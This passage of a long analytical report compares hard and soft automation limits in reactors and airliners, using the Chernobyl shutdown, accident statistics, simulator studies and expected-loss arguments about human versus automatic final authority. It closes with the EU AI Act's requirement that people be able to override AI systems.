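No automatic system enforced the 15-rod minimum, so the most important boundary at Chernobyl was only a written rule, neither a hard nor a soft limit. Operators depended on a computer about 50 metres from the control desk to calculate the reserve. The calculation took 10 to 15 minutes, and the computer became unreliable around the time of the test. INSAG thought the operators probably did not know the reserve at the critical moment. The operators understood the minimum as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not realise how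 strongly it affected the reactor's stability.

### How the shutdown added power

The upper part of an RBMK control rod absorbed neutrons. Below it hung a graphite section, called a displacer, which kept water out of the channel when the operators withdrew the absorber.

1. The displacer started in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it.
2. The rod moved down, and the absorber began to enter the top of the core.
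3. At the bottom, the displacer pushed water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, rose there.
4. Only when the absorber had moved further down did it suppress the reaction in the lower part of the core.

Engineers call this a "positive scram". It was dangerous at Chernobyl because the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, so it could happen in many channels at once. The chain reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core were also almost independent, so the absorbers entering the top did little to restrain the reaction in the lower half.

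The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to travel the full distance because the water in their narrow channels held them back. At a steady speed, a displacer would have needed about three seconds to push out the water beneath it, which was long enough for a runaway reaction.

INSAG concluded that the shutdown was probably a decisive contributory factor, but it was not certain what started the surge. Four of the eight coolant pumps slowed with the turbine, and the extra steam this produced probably began to raise the power before the rods moved. In a rebuttal published by Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, also rejected the revised account's claim that the high coolant flow had caused water to start boiling at the bottom of the core.

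Engineers had found the rod fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. According to the IAEA, people widely believed that the conditions in which the fault would matter would never occur.

### Would harder limits have saved Chernobyl?

Stopping the operators from disabling protection would probably not have saved the reactor. INSAG believed the blocked emergency cooling did not affect the accident. The trip on the loss of both turbines would have inserted the same faulty rods at the start of the test. INSAG no longer accepted its earlier statement that this trip would have saved the reactor.

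In the state that Unit 4 had reached, a trip could destroy the reactor, whereas the usual argument for a hard trip depends on a needless one losing only some electricity generation. That danger does not justify letting the operators block the trip, because they did not know about it and leaving the rods out would have kept an unstable reactor running. INSAG pointed out that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident.

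A hard limit on withdrawing the rods would have had a better chance. The reserve had been below the minimum for several hours on 25 April, so the limit could have taken effect long before the test, while more absorber was still in the core. INSAG's findings make this plausible, but INSAG did not calculate what would have happened.

Such a limit would have needed a better measurement than the reserve, because a calculation that takes 10 minutes is too slow to trigger a protective action. INSAG also warned that even a reserve of 15 rods did not guarantee safety, because the total does not show whether each rod is in a position to reduce the reaction at once. A simpler limit would have physically prevented operators from withdrawing rods completely. After the discovery at Ignalina, the chief engineering organisation had said it would restrict complete withdrawal, but it never did.

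After the accident, according to the IAEA, Soviet engineers sped up the shutdown system, added fixed absorbers to reduce the effect of steam, and gave operators a display of the reserve in the control room. They also made protection harder to disable. Operators at Chernobyl had been able to bypass a trip by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed it. The new rules prohibited bypassing emergency protection while the reactor was at power, and a bypass required two keys. Restricting bypasses would have helped little without the changes to the reactor and its shutdown system.

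## What accident rates and simulator studies show

Accidents that a limit prevents leave nothing to investigate, but the fleet that has the limit should have a lower accident rate. The most relevant category is loss of control in flight.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth began with the A320 in 1988 and has fly-by-wire and envelope protection. Airbus calculates that the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third's, and credits this partly to envelope protection. In the ten years to 2025, the third generation had 0.06 such accidents per million flights and the fourth had none.

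The fourth generation, as Airbus defines it, also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, along with Embraer's E-Jets, the Sukhoi Superjet and China's C919. The 737 MAX is in the third generation. The 91% figure therefore comes from comparing aircraft that have envelope protection with aircraft that mostly lack it, and cannot show whether hard limits work better than soft ones. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025, but not all of those aircraft have hard limits. Pilots of the A220, formerly Bombardier's CSeries, can fly without the protections.

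### What counts as loss of control

Airbus excludes accidents caused primarily by a system or component failure from its loss-of-control category. If a hard limit acted on false data and crashed an aircraft, as nearly happened to Lufthansa Flight 1829, the accident would probably count as a system failure. The loss-of-control rate may therefore omit accidents caused by malfunctioning protection, even though it includes the benefit of protection that works.

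Airbus also excludes test and acceptance flights, which would leave out the A320 that stalled near Perpignan. Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 crashed before the ten-year period in which the fourth generation's rate is zero.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives no loss-of-control rate by aircraft type. Its regional tables list 31 fatal accidents worldwide between 2016 and 2025, six of them involving loss of control. That count depends on how accidents are classified. MCAS pushed the nose down in both the Ethiopian 302 and Lion Air 610 crashes, but they seem to be in different categories. Ethiopian 302 is listed as a system failure, the only fatal accident in its region. Lion Air 610 is almost certainly one of the two loss-of-control accidents in the Asia-Pacific table, because that table has no fatal system failures.

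Boeing also appears to count the crash of an Emirates 777 at Dubai in August 2016 as a loss-of-control accident. Its figures show three fatal accidents for Middle Eastern airlines in the decade, one classed as a fire and two as loss of control, which together killed 128 people on board and one person outside. The single outside death matches the Dubai crash, in which a firefighter died and everyone aboard survived. If this reading is right, Boeing's figures include a fatal loss-of-control accident on a fourth-generation aircraft in a decade for which Airbus reports none. The two companies may simply have classified the crash differently, but with so few accidents, one classification decision can change the count from zero to one.

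### Other reasons for a lower rate

The 91% figure is based on averages over each generation's whole service life, so it partly reflects differences between periods. Flying became safer in general during those years. Werfelman (2018) reported 14 loss-of-control accidents in Boeing's data for 2008 to 2017, compared with the six in the latest decade. The fourth generation also did much of its flying recently. Two versions of Airbus' *Accident Rates* put its total at 257 million flights by the end of 2023 and 293 million by the end of 2025, so about an eighth of its flights took place in 2024 and 2025.

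The ten-year rates avoid most of this problem, but the two generations still differ in other ways:

- **Operators.** Airlines based in western and central Africa lost 11.6 aircraft per million departures between 2016 and 2025, about 60 times the North American rate of 0.19, according to Boeing. The African figure represents only six aircraft, but a type's record clearly depends on who flies it.
- **Age.** Third-generation aircraft still in service are older on average, and may have passed to airlines with less money for maintenance.
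- **Training.** Airbus itself credits better training, regulation and safety culture with part of the long-term improvement.
- **Routes.** A rate per flight treats one hour over Europe the same as 14 hours over the Pacific. Long flights spend more time in cruise, where Air France 447 stalled, but make fewer landings per hour.
- **Equipment.** Newer aircraft may have better displays, warnings and navigation as well as envelope protection.

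Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the side or end of the runway, give a rough idea of how much these other differences matter. Envelope protection does little to prevent them, yet Airbus finds that the fourth generation's rate of fatal excursions is 60% lower than the third's. Airbus attributes this partly to fly-by-wire and better energy management. If general improvements caused the whole 60% reduction, and reduced loss of control by the same proportion, the fourth generation's loss-of-control rate would be 40% of the third's. It is actually 9%, which leaves a large difference that envelope protection could explain.

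Boeing's figures for individual types give that explanation less support. The table lists Boeing's published accident rates alongside its accident counts for three families of short-haul aircraft. The rates include accidents from all causes, from each family's introduction to 2025.

| Aircraft | Airbus's generation | Fly-by-wire envelope protection | Fatal hull losses per million departures | All hull losses per million departures |
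|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-300/-400/-500 | Third | No | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | Third | No | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Airbus A320 family before the neo | Fourth | Yes, with hard limits | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The fatal accident rate fell by about 70% between the earlier and later families of 737, although neither has envelope protection. The later 737s and the A320s have almost the same rate. The A320 could still have fewer loss-of-control accidents, because these rates combine all kinds of accident, and it entered service about a decade before the later 737s, when flying was more dangerous. But the table shows that much of the gap between the generations comes from older third-generation aircraft, and that an airliner without envelope protection can be about as safe overall as one with it.

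### How many flights would settle it?

A larger fleet could in principle show whether hard limits prevent more losses of control than soft ones. Suppose that one group of aircraft has *a* fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights and another has *b*, and that both groups make the same number of flights. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs roughly

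N = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

million flights. The 7.85 comes from those two percentages. The first row below uses the third generation's recent rate and one that is 90% lower. The other rows are guesses at how hard and soft limits might differ.

| Rates compared (per million flights) | Flights needed in each group | Accidents expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.006 | About 180 million | 11 and 1 |
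| 0.02 and 0.01 | About 2.4 billion | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01 and 0.005 | About 4.7 billion | 47 and 24 |

Fourth-generation aircraft have flown enough to show a tenfold difference in accident rates from unprotected aircraft. Detecting a twofold difference between hard and soft limits would take far more flights. Fourth-generation aircraft not made by Airbus made about 4.4 million flights in 2025. At that rate they would need more than 500 years to reach 2.4 billion, and many of those flights would be in Embraers rather than 777s or 787s.

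A record of zero accidents also gives only an upper limit on the accident rate. If the true rate is *r* per million flights, the chance of no accidents in *N* million flights is e^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so zero accidents rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*N* per million flights.

If the fourth generation made 150 million flights in the decade without a fatal loss of control, its true rate could still be as high as 0.02 per million flights. At the third generation's rate of 0.06, those flights would have had nine such accidents on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 8,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the generations, though other differences between them could still be responsible.

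The same record is much weaker evidence when split by manufacturer. If Airbus aircraft made 79% of the 150 million flights, as they did in 2025, the upper limit on their accident rate would be 0.025 per million flights. For the remaining 31.5 million flights, the upper limit would be about 0.095, above the third generation's actual rate. Even if the aircraft on those flights were no safer than the third generation, they would have a 15% chance of having no accidents in the decade.

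Boeing's fatal accident rate for the 777 implies roughly 17 million departures since the aircraft entered service. If the Dubai crash is its only fatal loss of control, its rate for such accidents is about 0.06 per million departures, the same as the third generation's. But with only one accident, the 95% range runs from 0.0015 to 0.33, so the 777 could be far safer than the third generation or several times more dangerous.

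More years of data will help only slowly, partly because accidents are so rare. The airline association IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

The US industry's safety recommendation SE040 is consistent with this evidence because it calls for envelope protection with either hard or soft limits. It covers low speed and angle of attack, bank angle, and the uneven thrust that follows an engine failure. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, took the recommendation to Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier, and according to SKYbrary all four agreed to include envelope protection in future designs. A regulator could not use accident rates to justify requiring one kind of limit over the other.

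### A hard limit in the wrong place

Accidents are too rare to provide much data, but researchers can produce an emergency on every simulator run. They can also change the limits while keeping the aircraft, the weather and the task the same. Much of this research comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016) studied a weakness of fixed limits. Airbus chooses alpha-max for a wing in good condition. Ice can make a wing stall at an angle below alpha-max, and the limit then no longer prevents a stall, even though the control system is working correctly. The researchers' software estimated the real limits during flight and kept the maximum angle of attack 2° below the estimated stall angle. It also showed some of the limits on the pilot's display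 and made the sidestick stiffen, and then vibrate, as the aircraft approached a stall.

Seven airline pilots tried this system and a conventional one in a moving simulator that modeled an aircraft similar to the A320. All were qualified on the A330, and they averaged about 9,700 flying hours. They flew one scenario in which ice built up gradually during an approach to Amsterdam and another in which the aircraft met severe wind shear near Nice.

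In the icing scenario, the pilots kept significantly larger margins of speed, bank and angle of attack with the new system, and moved the stick more slowly. In one run with the conventional limits, a pilot briefly exceeded the angle at which the iced wing would stall. He noticed the loss of lift and corrected it, but less experienced pilots in the trial coped less well.

The new system made no measurable difference to how the pilots flew in the wind shear. They had practised a standard recovery many times, which was to apply full thrust and raise the nose to 20°, and they followed it whatever the display showed. Better information may not help much when pilots already have a well-practised procedure.

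Lombaerts and colleagues caution that seven pilots are too few for strong statistical conclusions. They also tested the new limits, display and stick forces together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The study compared fixed hard limits with hard limits that changed with the condition of the wing. The results suggest that a badly placed hard limit can give false reassurance, but a soft limit set for a clean wing would have the same problem, because its warnings would come too late.

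In *Investigation of Practical Flight Envelope Protection Systems for Small Aircraft*, Falkena, Borst and Mulder compared ways of enforcing limits in a computer model of a light aircraft. They favoured limiting the pilot's command before it reaches the flight control software, because this was more practical than the alternatives and performed almost as well as the best of them. They did not measure whether pilots do better with hard or soft limits. They do argue that a hard limit would very likely have destroyed China Airlines Flight 006, though the NTSB made no such finding.

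### Forces and vibrations

Later experiments at Delft focused on cues in the sidestick. An Airbus sidestick normally gives no sign that the computers are reducing the pilot's command. A motor-driven stick could signal this with forces similar to Boeing's warning forces while keeping the Airbus hard limit.

| Pilots | Cue | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Airbus pilots | Forces and vibrations together | Approaches with wind shear or icing | No significant change in performance, safety margins or workload |
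| 24 private and light-aircraft pilots | Vibrations that indicated which way to move the stick | Eight runs with wind shear, four with the cue and four without | No significant overall benefit; possibly faster learning |
| Two groups of 12 | Forces that guided the stick away from the limit, or no cue | Four runs with or without the cue, then four without it for everyone | Better protection from the first run, but worse flying when the cue was removed |

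The pilots generally liked the cues, including those that produced no measurable benefit, so their approval is weak evidence that a cue improves safety.

The guiding forces had the clearest effect. On the first run, pilots who felt them exceeded the angle-of-attack limit by less, or for less time, than pilots who had only vibrations. They also did better than pilots with no cue, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the pilots with no cue reached a similar level with practice. When the researchers removed the forces, the pilots who had trained with them flew less safely and said they were missing information.

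This is more direct evidence of dependence than the stalls of Flight 447 and Flight 8501, because the researchers removed the support and measured what happened next. However, they tested a guiding force over a few runs, not years of flying behind a hard limit. The result also suggests that soft limits carry a risk, because a pilot who has learned to find the edge of the envelope by feel may fly worse when a failure removes the force.

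### What a surprise would change

The pilots in the later experiments had received a detailed explanation of the cues and knew an emergency might come. In the last two experiments, they faced the same wind shear on every run, in a simulator that did not move. Like the 1999 flight tests of pull-ups, these experiments tested how well pilots handle something they expect. The crew of AirAsia 8501 had no such warning when their aircraft rolled, and were slow to react.

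Either design could work better when a pilot is surprised. A startled pilot may pull too hard, which a hard limit would contain and a soft one might not. But the pilot may also misunderstand what the computers are doing, and a sidestick without force cues does not help with that. A sudden force or vibration could add to the confusion, though, and the Delft researchers recommended testing for this.

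None of these experiments compared a hard limit with a soft one. Researchers could do this by giving two groups of airline pilots the same simulated aircraft with the same thresholds, and letting only one group exceed them. Each pilot would face just one unannounced emergency, because the same event would not surprise them again. Some pilots would need to face a real stall and others a false sensor reading, since a trial with only real dangers would favour the hard limit.

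Such a trial would be large for a simulator study but would involve far fewer flights than the fleet figures cover. If 30% of pilots lost control with one design and 15% with the other, researchers would need about 120 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the genuine and false emergencies separately would take about twice as many pilots.

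## Arguments about who should have final authority

The choice between hard and soft limits still depends partly on general arguments about people and automation, because accident rates and simulator studies don't settle it. Most of these arguments were first made about autopilots and warning systems, and some do not apply to a limit that acts for a few seconds in an emergency.

### The captain's responsibility

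Charles Billings of NASA made the best-known case for human authority. His *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) set out guidelines for what he called human-centred automation. Its central principle is that the human must remain the final authority over the automation, according to Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). In a later book, Billings traced the main problems of cockpit automation to its complexity, the coupling between its parts, its autonomy and its opacity to the crew.

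This diagnosis fits several accidents. The Asiana pilots did not understand the autothrottle's HOLD mode, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. But it doesn't settle who should have final authority, because a simple, visible hard limit could avoid most of these faults, and MCAS had them even though pilots could switch it off. The FAA design standard *Automation* (2003) takes a more modest lesson from Billings, that designers should automate a task when doing so supports the user, not merely because the technology is available.

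American law appears to go further. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it (eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency demands. An airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also gives the captain full authority, "without limitation, over other crewmembers".

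These rules are weak support for soft limits because they are mainly about authority among people. Permission to break a flight rule does not let a pilot move the elevator further than the flight control system allows. The FAA, which enforces section 91.3, also accepted the A320's hard limits after declining a request for an override.

Giving automation final authority raises a question of fairness. The captain of Qantas 72 was responsible for an aircraft that did not respond to his stick for two seconds. In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett described a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility in aviation regulations.

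Giving the pilot an override does not always give him enough control to be held responsible for the outcome. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that when there is too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to blame the human just because he had full authority. A control that a pilot cannot use in time, like the cut-out switches on the 737 MAX, mostly shifts the blame onto him.

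### Pilot error and designer error

Rogers's objection that hard limits replace pilot error with designer error has better support. Designers did not foresee the F-16's deep stall, the gusts at Bilbao or the two data spikes on Qantas 72. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, explains more generally that such systems need people because nobody can predict every event in a system's lifetime, so operators have to complete the design by adapting it to unforeseen situations.

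A pilot quoted by Finfrock (2015) was taking off from Tokyo when, just before V1 (the take-off decision speed), a red warning indicated that the flaps were set wrongly. He continued the take-off. If the flaps had really been up, the aircraft would have been 100 knots too slow, but maintenance staff later found a faulty switch. A computer with final authority and no other evidence might have braked hard unnecessarily near the end of the take-off run.

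The pilot made the right choice, but only after climbing above 10,000 feet did he work out that a genuine warning would have come when he first applied take-off power. A designer could have put that reasoning into the software years earlier, with no time pressure, so the story supports better fault detection as much as pilot authority.

A pilot's mistake usually affects one flight, but a software flaw is present on every aircraft that runs the software. MCAS contributed to two crashes in five months. However, engineers can remove a known flaw from a whole fleet, as Airbus did after Bilbao, and no training programme removes a human tendency so completely. The objection is therefore strongest for a new design, but it never disappears, because some flaws rarely show up in service. The flaw that caused the Qantas 72 upset did so only once in 28 million flight hours.

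Designers also set soft limits. Boeing chose the speed at which the low-speed alert sounded on Asiana 214, and it sounded too late. Rogers's argument supports giving pilots a way to override any faulty automatic function, whether the aircraft has hard or soft limits.

### Speed, consistency and stress

One argument for giving automation final authority is that people may have too little time to decide well. If an engine fails during take-off, a pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to slow down, according to Inagaki. OPSGROUP, a network for flight operators, cites a study in which almost half of all high-speed rejected take-offs were wrong decisions. That figure leaves out crews who continued, so it overstates how often pilots make the wrong decision overall.

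One compromise would be to let pilots call for automatic help when they want it. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's objection that anyone with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without it. The laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people managed their resources better if they chose when to hand over a tracking task. In others, tired people were less likely to use automation even when they were supposed to, and letting a computer choose the moment seemed to work better when workload changed abruptly. An emergency is most like an abrupt change in workload, though the subjects were doing laboratory tasks with no aircraft at risk.

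Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki studied the same question for a burst steam generator tube, the kind of accident that happened at Ginna. They simulated shutting off the coolant flow in one pipe. The work finished soonest, on average, when the automation gave the operator a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. The operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted first and reported afterwards. A short veto period might therefore add little delay in a plant, but in an aircraft it could last longer than the emergency.

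Consistency matters most when two aircraft have to act together. The collision avoidance system TCAS cannot move the controls. It tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany after both crews descended, although TCAS had told one of them to climb. Inagaki uses the collision to show how risky it is to do the opposite of a coordinated instruction, but he does not conclude that pilots must always obey. The system occasionally gives unnecessary instructions, and a pilot who is sure that one is wrong may disregard it.

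Leaving final authority unclear can be worse than giving it to either the human or the automation. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged go-around mode. He then decided to land but did not cancel the mode correctly. He used the elevators to descend while the autopilot used the stabiliser to climb, and each increased its inputs to counter the other's. The aircraft stalled and crashed. A clear rule giving priority to either the pilot or the autopilot would probably have ended the conflict earlier.

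### Skills the automation takes away

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an argument that is a problem for both sides. Designers automate a task to replace human control and problem-solving, yet they still need a human for whatever the automation cannot handle, and that human gets little practice. According to an article reposted on captnemo.in, the main paradox is that the more reliable the automation is, the less its operator may be able to contribute. When something unexpected happens, that operator has to step in at once and make no mistakes.

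The argument applies most directly to autopilots, which do the flying for hours. A hard limit operates in the background while the pilot flies. The University of Illinois paper *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a similar prototype, in which the automation monitors the pilot and intervenes when needed. A hard limit does prevent pilots from gaining experience of approaching a stall without help, but few airline pilots get that experience in normal service on any aircraft.

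Warnings can create dependence too. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which 20 students used a cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to notice for themselves when the car ahead braked too hard for the system. In the next seven, an alert warned them. On the eleventh, the alert failed to sound, and they reacted significantly late. A soft limit that relies on warnings could therefore also erode vigilance.

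A rough calculation shows when this erosion would outweigh the protection. Suppose the protection is missing in a fraction *f* of the upsets where a crew needs it, and always works in the rest. Suppose also that relying on it makes a crew *k* times as likely to lose control when it is missing. The protection still reduces losses of control overall as long as

f × k < 1.

If the protection is missing in one upset in 1,000, pilots would have to become more than 1,000 times worse at handling upsets before the protection did net harm. But the failure that removes the protection may also cause the upset, as on Air France 447. If that means the protection is missing in one upset in five, pilots need only become five times worse. Nobody appears to have measured how often the protection is missing in upsets or how much worse airline crews become. Bainbridge's argument is therefore most serious for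 protections that depend on the same sensors as the instruments the pilot will need when the protection fails. An override would not help, because it does not restore the pilot's skill.

### The rejected take-off

In work on take-offs, Inagaki asks who should have authority at a given moment rather than in general. When an engine fails, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below the speed V1, and otherwise to take off and make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. *Automated V1* (2016), a position paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes the risk of running off the runway after a rejected take-off as still significant.

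His model begins when an engine-failure alert appears. It compares the expected loss, the average cost of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, when the pilot decides and when a computer decides. The result depends on:

- the chance that the alert is false;
- the chance that the pilot misreads the situation or cannot decide whether the alert is genuine, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms;
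- the aircraft's speed relative to V1, which sets the time available;
- the cost of a wrong or late decision, which varies with the situation.

Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have final authority. The pilot should have it when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

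A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10% of alerts are false and the computer stops the aircraft at every alert. The pilot recognises every false alert, but one time in ten he hesitates and stops too late. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| Speed | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a late stop | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
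| Almost at V1 | 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 |

At low speed, the benefit of having a pilot who can recognise a false alert outweighs the harm from a small delay, but near V1 the same delay can cause the aircraft to run off the end of the runway.

Better displays can reduce the pilot's disadvantage. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the pilot has to interpret the message. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But according to Inagaki, the improved display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

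The model covers only what happens after an engine-failure alert, but take-offs can go wrong in other ways. OPSGROUP mentions a 2017 accident in which the crew of an MD-83 were right to stop above V1. A computer following the standard rule would have continued the take-off. An incident report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation describes stopping at such speeds as a dilemma, partly because the guidance leaves so much to the pilot's judgement. If authority depends on speed, the crew also have to know who has it at any given moment.

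### Blocking a wrong action

A hard limit blocks an action rather than starting one, as a take-off computer would. In their 2012 paper, Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed blocking using the example of a driver who begins to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel (a soft limit), or temporarily ignore the driver's steering (a hard limit).

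If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chance that a hard limit prevents the collision is

P(detects the lane change) × P(detects the danger).

The hard limit prevents a collision if both detections succeed. The soft limit and the warning also require the driver to give up the lane change, so they can never prevent a larger share of collisions than the hard limit. Suppose, for illustration, that each detection succeeds 95% of the time, and that 80% of drivers give up when the wheel stiffens and 60% when they hear a warning. The hard limit then prevents 90% of the collisions, the soft limit 72% and the warning 54%.

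The warning, the stiff wheel and the hard limit interfere equally often when the lane is clear and the computer wrongly detects a danger. But a driver can ignore the warning or push through the stiff wheel, while the hard limit prevents a safe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it is hard to make such errors rare, because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

In earlier simulator experiments where the computer never made a mistake, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a hard limit on changing lanes. The two researchers suggest that people may resist automation more when it forbids what they want to do, and propose letting the human take authority back. Their formulas do not show that this is safer. The formulas count collisions prevented and lane changes wrongly blocked, but do not measure how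 much either matters.

### A rule based on expected loss

A complete analysis also weighs each error by the harm it does. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) weighed errors by probability and harm to decide whether a human or automation should detect a failure. Applied to authority limits, the same method generalizes the earlier comparison for reactor trips.

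Suppose the human and the limit conflict, and exactly one of them is right. Let *h* be the chance that the human is wrong and *A* the loss from letting him act when he is. Let *m* be the chance that the limit is wrong, which is 1 − *h*, and *B* the loss from blocking him when it is. If the human always gets his way, the expected loss is *hA*. If the limit always prevails, it is *mB*. A hard limit is therefore better when

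h × A > m × B.

For a reactor trip, *B* is so small that the limit is nearly always the better choice. In an aircraft, the choice depends much more on *h* and *m*.

A pilot may pull back on the stick when alpha protection is limiting the angle of attack to prevent a stall. In an illustrative example, a pilot pulls too hard near a stall once in 100,000 flights, and false data activates the protection once in 10 million. The limit is then wrong in about 1% of conflicts. In this example, a stall causes 100 units of harm and a needless nose-down command causes 60.

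Now suppose there are signs of a sensor fault. The aircraft is cruising at a normal speed with its nose at a normal angle, and the measured angle of attack has not changed for minutes. If such signs accompany 90% of false activations but only one in 1,000 genuine ones, they are 900 times as likely when the activation is false. They therefore raise the odds that the activation is false from 1:100 to 9:1.

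| Evidence | Human wrong (*h*) | *h* × *A* | Limit wrong (*m*) | *m* × *B* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a fault | 99% | 99 | 1% | 0.6 | Hard limit |
| Signs of a sensor fault | 10% | 10 | 90% | 54 | Let the pilot override |

The stakes are the same in both rows, and only the evidence differs. A designer who had to choose one rule for every conflict would choose the hard limit, which would be wrong on a flight like Lufthansa 1829, where the crew had time to use the evidence.

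A limit that switches itself off when evidence suggests it is acting in error would do better than one that is always hard or always soft. The redesigned MCAS does so when its two sensors disagree, whereas the cut-out switch that Rogers proposed would leave that decision to the pilot.

The rule so far assumes that the human always gets past a soft limit, which is too simple. If a pilot who is wrong persists with probability *a*, and one who is right persists with probability *b*, the hard limit is better when

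h × a × A > m × b × B.

A good soft limit stops most mistaken pilots and few correct ones. When there is no sign of a fault, even a soft limit that stopped nine out of ten mistaken pilots and no correct ones would do worse than the hard limit, by 9.9 to 0.6. Where pilots lack the time, strength or knowledge to persist, *b* falls towards zero, and few correct pilots can override the soft limit when it is wrong.

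Designers may badly underestimate *m*, as Airbus did before Qantas 72. In this example, if false activations were 100 times as common, each side would be wrong half the time, and the hard limit would still come out ahead by 50 to 30. Counting every full pull on the stick as a human error, however, could unfairly favour hard limits. An Airbus pilot who pulls fully back may be asking for the most lift the wing can give, as he was trained to do. The limit would then be credited with preventing stalls that the pilot never intended to risk.

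### Artificial intelligence

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or override its output and stop it safely. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 14 does not apply directly to AI covered by the EU's aviation safety law, but future rules under that law must take the article's requirements into account.

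EASA's 2025 proposals on AI trustworthiness cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous ones for later. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint guidance, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators start from existing safety engineering principles and ask developers to consider how people will work with the system.

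The comparison with aircraft and reactors is weaker for learned systems. Airbus's test pilots can find the stall angle and set alpha-max just below it, and a plant's engineers can test a trip at its set point. A system that learns from data may have a boundary that nobody chose, and retraining can move it. Tests can sample its behaviour but may not verify it for every input. This makes it very hard to estimate the chance that the limit is wrong, which is required to apply the expected-loss rule. Engineers could enclose the learned system in a separate, fixed limit if they can define the danger in measurable terms.
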